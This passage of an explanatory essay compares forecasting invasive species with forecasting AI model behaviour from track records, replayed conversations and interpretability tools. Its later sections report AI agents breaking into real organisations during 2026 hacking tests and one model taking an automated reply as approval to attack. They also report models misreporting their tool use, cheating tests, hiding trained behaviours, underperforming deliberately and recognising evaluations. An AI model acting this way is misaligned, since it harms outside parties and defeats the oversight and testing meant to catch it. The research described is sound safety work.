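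Another method predicts new weeds from which weeds tend to occur together. Suppose one region has weeds 1 to 10 and another has weeds 1 to 9. The second region evidently suits similar plants, so weed 10 would probably do well there too. Morin, Paini and Randall (2013), in *Can Global Weed Assemblages Be Used to Predict Future Weeds?*, made this comparison for 187 regions and 6,690 kinds of plant at once.

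Morin and colleagues used a self-organising map, a type of neural network that groups similar cases. The map had 72 units, each with a number between 0 and 1 for every plant. The computer repeatedly matched each region to the unit that most resembled its list of weeds, then adjusted the numbers in that unit and its neighbours to bring them closer to the list. A plant's final number in a region's unit measures how strongly the plant is associated with weed lists like that region's. They used these numbers to rank 1,599 plants that were absent from Australia by how likely they were to become weeds there. In New South Wales and Victoria, Eurasian watermilfoil, a water plant, ranked highest, at 0.47.

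The top plant for South Australia scored only 0.14, probably more because of poor record-keeping than because the state resists weeds. The database listed just 126 weeds for South Australia and three for Tasmania, compared with 2,235 for New South Wales. New South Wales and Victoria fell into the same unit, partly because the researchers had copied 1,971 entries for "South-Eastern Australia" into both lists. In an earlier test on insect pests, altering up to 20% of the data hardly changed the rankings, but having almost no data for a state is a more serious problem.

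Morin and colleagues considered the database the most important limitation. Its sources often list a plant as a weed because somebody finds it troublesome, not because anyone has measured its effects. The data also don't distinguish between a plant that is absent from a region and one that grows there harmlessly, since both have a blank record.

The method can suggest where a known weed might cause trouble next, but it can't assess a plant that has never been a weed anywhere. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers even excluded plants recorded as weeds in only one or two regions, reasoning that these would rarely rank highly.

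### Predicting how much damage an invader will do

A species with a long record may still do more damage in one place than in another. Ricciardi describes an invader's impact as the product of its abundance, the effect of each individual, and a factor for the community it enters. A record of damage elsewhere predicts the size of future damage well only if all three are similar in the new place or officials can allow for the differences.

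The zebra mussel shows both the value and the limits of such a record. It comes from the basins of the Black and Caspian Seas, spread across Europe over about two centuries and reached the Great Lakes in the mid-1980s. Ricciardi compared nine of its effects on lakes in Europe and North America, such as clearer water, less plankton and more water plants, and all nine went in the same direction on both continents. But the decline of native mussels was weak in Europe and severe in North America. A forecast based on European lakes would have correctly predicted the direction of every effect but badly underestimated the decline of native mussels, which was one of the worst.

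Several differences may explain this. Zebra mussels reach lower densities in Europe, and European mussels had lived alongside them before the last ice age. Europe also has only about 12 native freshwater mussel species to lose, compared with 297 in North America. Some European declines may also have gone unrecorded.

To predict the size of the damage, Ricciardi used regression, which fits a line or curve relating one measurement to another. Zebra mussels settle on the shells of native mussels and can smother them. Across 62 observations, the number attached to each native mussel (*y*) depended on the number of zebra mussels per square metre (*x*):

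log *y* = 0.74 log *x* − 0.88.

The equation gives about 22 zebra mussels on each native mussel at a density of 1,000 zebra mussels per square metre, and about 120 at 10,000. It accounts for 82% of the variation in the logarithm of *y*. The relationship differed somewhat between the Great Lakes region and the Mississippi basin, but most of the Mississippi observations fell within the statistical limits of the Great Lakes model.

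Another regression, based on 29 observations, relates deaths to the weight of the attached zebra mussels divided by the weight of the native mussels carrying them. It accounts for 75% of the variation in deaths. When the zebra mussels weigh 40% as much as their hosts, the equation predicts that about half of the native mussels will have died recently. Ricciardi expected populations carrying more than their own weight to disappear or almost disappear. In Ontario's Rideau River, native mussels died out soon after the ratio peaked at 1.8.

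These forecasts are useful to someone managing an invaded river, but before an invasion nobody knows how many zebra mussels there will be. Ricciardi proposes predicting their density from the habitat, since they do best on hard surfaces in water rich in calcium, and then predicting the damage from the density. Any error in the estimated density carries over into the estimated damage. It is also hard to predict when the damage will happen. People introduced the Nile perch to Lake Victoria in about 1954, and it remained scarce until the 1980s. Its numbers then rose sharply, and together with pollution it may have caused the loss of hundreds of native fish species.

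### How many invaders have enough data?

The zebra mussel is exceptionally well studied. In *Is invasion history a useful tool for predicting the impacts*, Kulhanek, Ricciardi and Leung (2011) checked whether the same approach would work for 19 other aquatic species on the IUCN's list of 100 of the world's worst invaders. They found 237 studies of ecological impact, 46 of them on common carp and only one on the walking catfish.

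They sorted the findings into 66 kinds of impact, such as the effect of rainbow trout on native fish. Only 23 kinds had enough findings to test whether the effect usually went in the same direction, and in 21 of them it did. For example, all 15 findings on rainbow trout and native fish were negative. One exception was the effect of carp on zooplankton, which increased in five findings and decreased in five.

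This consistency is encouraging, but it applies only where researchers reported a change. A study that found no damage would not count as a disagreement. The result therefore shows the probable direction of an effect if one occurs, but not how likely one is to occur.

To predict how much damage an invader does, Kulhanek and colleagues modelled common carp, which stir up mud and uproot plants as they feed. They used regression to relate cloudiness, nutrients, plant density and other measures of a water body to the weight of carp per hectare. They gave each study its own starting level, so that a pond that was already muddy would not count as heavily damaged. They then predicted 23 measurements from ten studies that they had not used to fit the model for that type of impact. The predictions accounted for 91% of the variation.

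That figure probably overstates how well the carp models predict. Each prediction started from measurements taken at the same site without carp, and the test pooled seven kinds of measurement with very different typical values. A model could score well partly by predicting that a nutrient-rich pond would stay nutrient-rich. The carp data also came mainly from short experiments in controlled conditions, and Kulhanek and colleagues could not test the models on natural invasions.

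Most of the other species had too few comparable studies to build such a model. Besides carp, only seven of the 19 had at least five studies that measured the same kind of damage in comparable ways. Three more had enough findings to test the direction of an effect but not its size. The remaining eight had too few for either, although they are among the world's most notorious invaders. Kulhanek and colleagues point out that some well-studied invaders, such as the rusty crayfish, are not on the IUCN list, so usable records also exist for species outside these 19.

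Even a well-documented invader may have no single level of harm. *The impacts of biological invasions* (Haubrock, Everts and colleagues, 2025) describes two spinefoot fishes that have turned Mediterranean algal forests into bare rock. The same fishes rank first in Cyprus's catch by both weight and value.

### A bad record without an invasion

Relying on history also produces false alarms. The National Research Council committee cited species that had bad records but entered the United States repeatedly without causing trouble. An official should count those entries as part of the record. Under the formula used earlier, a species that has succeeded in all three of its introductions has a 64% chance of succeeding in the next. If it then fails in ten entries to the United States, its chance falls to about 21%, which is still twice the average.

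The right figure could be higher or lower, because ten entries into one country are not independent trials. If cold winters killed every arrival, the next one will probably die too. If each entry involved only a few individuals, the failures are weak evidence that a larger shipment would also fail.

A species can also establish and then do less damage than its record suggests. The committee's example is the Russian wheat aphid, a wheat pest in many of the countries it has invaded. By 2002 it had not devastated American wheat as it had crops elsewhere. But the authorities had moved to control it without waiting for prolonged monitoring, so the smaller losses don't prove the warning wrong.

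## Predicting AI behaviour from observed behaviour

A company about to release an AI model is in much the same position as the official in Honolulu. It can look up how the model, or a similar one, has behaved, but it has to guess how the model will behave in a new setting. None of the ecologists or AI researchers cited here make this comparison, so it rests only on how closely the two situations match.

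| In ecology | In AI |
|---|---|
| Species | Model, a trained neural network such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude |
| New region | New deployment, with its own users, tools and safeguards |
| Invasion history | Track record, the behaviour people have observed in tests and in use |
| Close relative | Earlier model from the same developer |
| Number of individuals released | Number of times people use the model |
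| First-time invader | Failure of a kind that no earlier model has shown |

In one respect, a track record should work better for models than for species. A developer can run exact copies of a model under identical conditions as many times as its budget allows, which biologists cannot do with a flock of birds released on an island.

In another respect, predicting from a past record should work worse for AI, because developers replace their models quickly, whereas the miconia in Hawaii was the same species as the miconia on Tahiti. OpenAI went through four deployments in its GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. By the time a model has a long record, its developer may be about to release a successor, and the record will then be that of a related model. Such a record can mislead, as with the round goby and the tubenose goby in the Great Lakes.

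### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of its uses. The chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence, a tester sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about one in 1,000. At that rate, a model used a million times would fail about 1,000 times. Lowering the limit to one in 10 million would take 30 million trials without a failure.

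Even this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A species' repeated entries into one cold country are not independent trials, and three thousand rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than asking it once.

### Counting near misses

The 3/*n* rule counts all clean trials equally, although some come closer to failure than others. A language model's replies are partly random, so a model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test question's chance of producing a given bad reply, which they call its elicitation probability. They then estimate the highest elicitation probability to expect among a much larger number of questions.

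An example with invented figures shows how. Testers try 1,000 questions. The riskiest 1% each have at least a 1 in 10⁴ chance of a bad reply, and the single riskiest has a 1 in 10² chance. Going from one question in 100 to one in 1,000 has halved the exponent, from 4 to 2. Jones and colleagues found that this pattern tends to continue, so that every further tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by about the same factor. The riskiest of 10,000 questions would then have a 1 in 10 chance of a bad reply, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a 1 in 3 chance. Testers who had never seen a bad reply could still predict that users would get one. (The real method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test, after transforming them, instead of relying on two points.)

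The researchers tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated up to 100,000 questions for each substance, made forecasts from a small sample and compared them with the results from a large one. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

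That is useful for a safety team that would otherwise know only that nothing had gone wrong yet. But across all the sample sizes, some as small as 100 questions, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. A minority of forecasts must have missed by much more than that. Underestimates are the worse mistake here because they falsely reassure people, and the method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

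Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to gain power or avoid being shut down, using multiple-choice questions and 100,000 sets of background instructions. Their forecast of the highest chance of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average. It was off by 0.14 for questions on which no instructions in the test sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. The researchers caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might not match what it does in open-ended work.

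All these forecasts assume that the test questions and the real ones come from the same distribution. They extrapolate only to a larger number of similar questions. People who want to misuse a model will change their questions until something works, and the forecasts don't account for that.

### Replaying real conversations

One way to get representative questions is to use real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how they did this at OpenAI. They took people's conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off just before one of the model's replies and had the new model write that reply. Another model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the new model had used. They used the share of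 bad replies as the forecast.

The main test was GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at how the model had behaved in real use, though they had updated the method after the model was released. They also applied the method retrospectively to earlier releases. They could compare it with OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before, in 13 cases where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the usual tests did so in seven.

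It is harder to beat a forecast that uses only the predecessor's record and assumes that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was more accurate than this forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better on average. The main reason is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so the old record was a good guide. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying was more accurate eight times out of 11. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in nine.

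Across three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are many times more common than others, so any forecast that distinguishes the common kinds from the rare ones will score well.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real service, and much less to changes in what people asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Engineers may be able to fix these differences,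 but the next developer to try the method won't know in advance which details of its copy are wrong.

Calculator hacking is also the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers know of in ChatGPT during the period. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and they found afterwards that a replay would have revealed it before release. This is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of turning up in a replay of one million.

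Replaying is harder for an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, because the tools' results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Running an untested agent on the live versions could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools, giving it access to the original session and a copy of the code. They tried this on coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. When a third model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

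Few people outside OpenAI can check these results because, as the company acknowledges, labs usually cannot share private conversations, which are often the most informative evidence. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with public chats from 2023 and 2024, and the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outside group could still use predictions this accurate to learn roughly which problems are common.

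### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations while developers and outside testers were measuring how well the agents could hack. These cases let us ask whether a record of early failures would have predicted later ones.

The earliest of Anthropic's cases dates from April. According to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and announced in late July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations in six of them. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data.

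Anthropic had gone looking because in July agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* describes another case, at Meta, where a model attacked an outside service after a mistake in the test's set-up gave it internet access.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs, and finds no evidence that they caused harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on 4 August. In late September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an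 OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

The April case could have warned OpenAI and others about what happened in July if anyone had published it in time. As with the emerald ash borer in China, the evidence existed but did not reach the people who needed it. AISI had less excuse, because the Hugging Face breach was already public when its own incident began. In effect, AISI relied on the good record of earlier models. It says it had accepted the risk of giving those models open internet access and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

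The early cases were enough to predict the general kind of trouble, but not to estimate a reliable rate. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten in 122 are about one in 12, nearly 2,000 times the rate. Much of the gap is probably because AISI's agents had more opportunity. AISI gave them internet access on purpose, and OpenAI points out that nobody had told them explicitly how they could and could not use it. Most of Anthropic's runs presumably gave the model no way to reach a real company, so they resemble the Taiwanese fish that never left their aquariums. For the OpenAI and Meta break-ins, we don't know how many runs were uneventful, so we can't calculate a rate.

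AISI's counts also show that a short clean record proves little. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models had 44 clean runs between them, or about nine each. The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few trials, but the full equation gives an upper limit of 28% for nine clean runs, so any of those five models could be as prone to unsanctioned action as Mythos 5.

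The runs were also not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online for others, which agents in later runs found and used. Ten bad runs are therefore weaker evidence about the model's tendencies than ten independent failures would be, but they give more reason to worry about running many agents at once.

### When the successor behaves differently

By September AISI was deliberately testing for this behaviour in a simulation, with the developer's cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. A forecast of Astra's rate based on Sol's would have been too low by a factor of almost five.

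Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

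In OpenAI's tests, the two models rank the other way round. OpenAI reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also found Astra much less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work.

Both results could be right, because the tests resemble different situations. OpenAI's coding tasks are close to what most users do all day, while AISI's simulation, with its hacking goal and weakened safeguards, is closer to the conditions of the July incidents. This difference matters more than OpenAI's commercial interest in finding its model safe. OpenAI's figures are more useful for choosing a coding assistant, and AISI's are more useful for deciding how securely to contain an agent during a hacking test. The New Zealand mud snail was also hard to rate with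 a single score.

A newer model can also behave better than its predecessors. Three Claude models took part in the break-ins that Anthropic found, and Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how they responded to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached real systems and continued. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest, a research prototype, concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. There was only one incident per model, so the improvement could easily be chance.

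Records of what a model can do go out of date even faster than records of what it tends to do. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published on 1 December. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Sol's failures were accurate evidence of its own abilities but didn't help predict what the next model could do.

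The simulation was easier than a real break-in in some ways, since no human defenders were watching and a network error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as outdated. By that advice, these analyses go out of date much sooner than a plant's record, which ecologists can still use when it dates from the 1930s.

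AISI calls information from earlier incidents a valuable tool for assessing a model, but says that a full assessment also requires spotting failures that no earlier model has shown. It describes this as an urgent and open question. Seebens and colleagues' count of first-time invaders points to a similar limit in predicting invasions from past records.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A plant grows the same way whether or not a botanist is watching, but a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). If it does, a clean record in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

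Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by having separate copies of the model classify transcripts of its work. The copies classified 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. This is the best argument for replaying conversations, even though forecasts from replays were only slightly more accurate than forecasts from the predecessor's record.

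A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working. In 27% of runs in a set of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its developers do not share), GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It might also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the share of test runs in which it did so could be anywhere from 27% to nearly all.

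That uncertainty greatly affects the upper limit given by the 3/*n* rule. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure but behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 27% of them, about 2,200 still provide evidence about real use, and the upper limit on its real failure rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.14%. If it recognises 99%, only 30 do, and the limit is 10%. In that case, more tests of the same kind would lower the limit slowly, because only one in every hundred adds information about real use.

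Evaluation awareness can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. An agent that would hold back on the real internet may attack freely in what it believes is a simulation. In the Anthropic break-ins, the prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, and some mistook real companies for part of the exercise. AISI names evaluation awareness as the main limitation of its September results, since Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were simulated. The 29.2% figure could therefore be too high or too low for the real internet. Some of AISI's agents attacked real targets in July, and AISI still can't be certain when they understood that the targets were real.

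## Predicting AI behaviour from internal mechanism

An AI agent may type the same commands whether it recognises that a company is real or takes it for a simulation, so researchers can't tell which from its actions alone. Mechanistic interpretability tries to answer such questions by examining the computations that produce a model's behaviour. Its closest counterpart in ecology is the study of traits, because a researcher can inspect a model before its release, just as a botanist can weigh a plant's seeds before anyone ships the plant.

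### What researchers measure

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record all these numbers, but it is hard to find out what they mean.

One approach is to look for a direction, which is a pattern of change across the whole list of activations that goes with a recognisable property. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how Chen and colleagues did this for character traits, using what they call persona vectors. For flattery, researchers would collect replies that flatter the user and replies that don't, average the activations in each group, and subtract the second average from the first. If two of the activations average 3 and 1 in flattering replies and 1 and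 1 in the others, the matching entries in the vector are 2 and 0. Engineers can then monitor how far a model's activations lie along the vector, or suppress the trait by subtracting some of the vector from the activations while the model runs. This could be useful after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), which can change a model's character in ways nobody wanted.

Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second neural network that breaks the original model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature with a short description, usually written by another AI model. A circuit is a group of connected parts of the original model that together carry out a step of its computation.

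The best-known case for interpretability tools is Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues that nobody can stop AI's progress but that people can influence what gets built first. He wants a tool like a very precise MRI scanner that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He starts from a gap in the track record. Training could make a model deceive people or seek power, but he saw no solid evidence of this from real use, because nobody could detect such thoughts inside a model. According to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models*, he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027.

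Researchers can find a dangerous feature with one successful search, but they can't rule out danger without a complete list of the model's features. If they could label 99% of the features correctly, the one that mattered might still be in the other 1%. Even a complete list would show only what the model represents. Any model trained on a chemistry textbook represents poisons, even if it refuses to help poisoners, so researchers also need to know how the model uses each feature.

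### Predicting without finding the cause

A species trait can go with invasiveness without causing it, and a feature inside a neural network can likewise go with a behaviour without causing it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. A model could learn either of two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also come after an opening bracket that it matches. `(())` passes both rules, while `))((` passes only the counting rule. Every training string passed both rules or failed both, so a model could score perfectly with either. All 270 models got at least 99% of such strings right.

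The researchers wanted to predict which rule each model would apply to strings like `))((`, using only its activity on familiar strings. They looked at attention heads, the components that determine how much weight the model gives to each earlier token. In some models, a head's weights distinguished the positions where the closing brackets up to that point outnumbered the opening ones. This information is mainly useful for checking nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Of all the models that mostly followed the rule, 68% had such a head.

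Behaviour on familiar strings could not have predicted this, because the models all behaved almost identically there. The competing predictor was each model's training settings, such as its number of layers. Predicting from these settings is like judging a species by its close relatives, because it relies on how other models with similar settings turned out. The table shows how often each kind of evidence ranked a model that followed the nesting rule above one that did not.

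| Evidence used | Other models with these settings available | No other models with these settings available |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 95% | 54% |
| Bracket-tracking head | 85% | 73% |
| General attention statistics | 88% | 75% |

The record of similar models was the best guide in the cases it covered. In other cases it was barely better than chance, while the internal evidence still had some value. This is the best experimental support for Amodei's hope that internals can help where there is no record. But the researchers already knew the two candidate rules, and they had to fit the statistical model in the last row to other models whose behaviour on the new strings was known. A tester who thought of trying `))((` could also have learned the answer immediately by running the model on it.

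Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads caused the behaviour they predicted. They made the attention heads weight all earlier tokens equally, which removes any bracket-tracking. Models with one type of bracket-tracking head then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected. Models with another type followed it more often, even though that type was just as good a predictor. An engineer who removed those heads to get rid of the nesting rule would have strengthened it. The larger flowers on the more widespread form of flowering rush may be a similar case, since they are correlated with its success but probably don't explain it.

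A correlate like this is enough for a forecast as long as nothing changes, but anyone who wants to alter the behaviour or use the model somewhere new needs to know the cause. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, in which a model's internals might track a person's gender directly or use the person's profession as a proxy. Repeating the analysis can support both readings. To learn which one to act on, researchers need new data for which the two readings lead to different predictions.

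A causal test run only on familiar inputs can also mislead. Flattening the attention in Li and colleagues' models reduced accuracy on familiar strings by 0.6% on average, but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were weakly correlated, at 0.24. Someone who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

### Ten decisions and a look inside

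Whether a model's internals improve predictions based on its observed behaviour depends on how much that behaviour already reveals. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. Some agents also received the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases.

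The researchers also trained some models to state their rule truthfully when asked to explain a decision, and others to give a false explanation based on the wrong facts. The rest received no training in explanation. The table shows the share of decisions the agents predicted correctly.

| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
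| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact contributed to a decision, was the most useful internal tool. It was also the best source of information when the models gave no explanation or a false one, though it added only four or five percentage points. When the models explained their decisions truthfully, those explanations were more useful. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement.

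Zhong and colleagues also found a way to make better use of the record without looking inside the model. They tried a program that considered only decision trees, the kind of rule they had planted, and took a majority vote among those that fitted the ten decisions. It predicted 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% of decisions correctly in the three conditions, which was close to relevance patching. But the program relied on knowing what form the model's rule took, and nobody knows that outside an experiment.

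Most of the tools failed because they picked up what the model had read, whether or not it affected the decision. In the car-buying task, the identity of the fact being scored explained 47% of the variation in one tool's scores, and whether that fact belonged to the hidden rule explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. A complete list of what a model represents would have the same weakness as the first tool unless it also recorded what effect each item has.

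Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2).

Here *I* measures how much information the tool's output adds about a new decision, given the new case, the ten examples and the model's own explanation. A tool that only repeats information already in these sources has *I* = 0 and can't improve the best possible prediction. If *I* is 0.005 nats (a unit of information), the gain is at most √0.0025, or five percentage points.

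Internal tools have more room to improve predictions when the record of past decisions is short. When the agents saw only three decisions, relevance patching improved accuracy by about ten points if the models gave no explanation or a false one. This gain shrank as the agents saw more decisions. The models were small and their rules were artificially simple. Because these conditions were favourable, the researchers take the failures of the other tools as a bad sign for harder cases.

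### Searching for a planted behaviour

Predicting a yes-or-no decision is easier than finding a problem that nobody has described. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, which did not all have the same access to the model, to find it. Three succeeded, but four teams are too few to show which kind of access explained their success.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a similar contest on a much larger scale, with AI agents as the investigators. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

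Agents that could only talk to the model succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had a helper model write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, without the usual chat format. Two other tools that generated many varied prompts also passed 50%. No tool that used the model's internals did as well as these three. One that pushed the model's activations towards "honesty" cut success to 22.3%, partly because the model then confessed to faults it did not have.

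How much the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Among models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and then received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing, the tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and received the same training against confessing. After the stronger kind, they reduced success by about four points for both groups. The outside tools also helped little with the hardest models, where none beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

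One hidden behaviour was a bias against AI regulation. In one version of the model, agents found it in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, but in eight when they used a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. With each of two outside tools, they found it in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agents find this, but when the agents made the model write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

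Some of the internal tools' failures occurred because the agents did not use good evidence the tools had found. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the right answers only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may make better use of their tools. They also cite a 2025 contest by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators with only outside access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming, so outside tests are not always enough either.

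### Behaviour that nobody planted

Behaviours that researchers deliberately train into a model may be unusually easy to detect from its internals, because narrow training leaves traces unrelated to the conversation. For example, if researchers train a model to keep a word secret, that word can appear in its activations when nothing in the text calls for it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools for examining a model's internals on odd behaviours that had arisen without such training.

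In one study, researchers ran models on real users' prompts. An AI agent then picked out surprising replies and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. In one case, 26 of 30 replies from Google's Gemma misdescribed a short piece of code that produced random numbers. The names of two parameters, "max" and "min", had misled the model about what the code did. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 replies.

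The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into questions about whether a given edit would change a given behaviour. A second AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and answered them with or without one of the tools. Besides a sparse autoencoder, the tools included two that describe activations in ordinary language. The test for Gemma had 1,294 questions, and the answer to half of them was yes. None of the tools helped. Across all settings, adding a tool changed how often the agent ranked a true claim above a false one by −1.2 to +0.4 percentage points, and every result was consistent with no effect. The conclusion was the same when other AI models made the predictions.

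The tools' output usually included both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. The output of one language-based tool explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The agent had to guess at causes from things that appeared near each other, as an ecologist must when she has only a list of invaders' traits.

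Some researchers see interpretability mainly as a source of ideas to test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which researchers had used an interpretability tool to find a possible explanation for a model's odd behaviour. They gave only a description of each behaviour to two AI models trained before the cases were published. In at least 60% of attempts at each case, the published explanation was among the model's first three guesses. Four cases is a small sample, and a tool could still help by scanning thousands of conversations for anything unusual. But the result fits an older critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which argued that most things people want to do with interpretability are probably easier by other means.

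The agents could read the model's activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The finding is therefore evidence against predicting behaviour by reading internals, but it does not show how well a causal account built by intervening on those internals would predict it.

### Can internals show that a model is safe?

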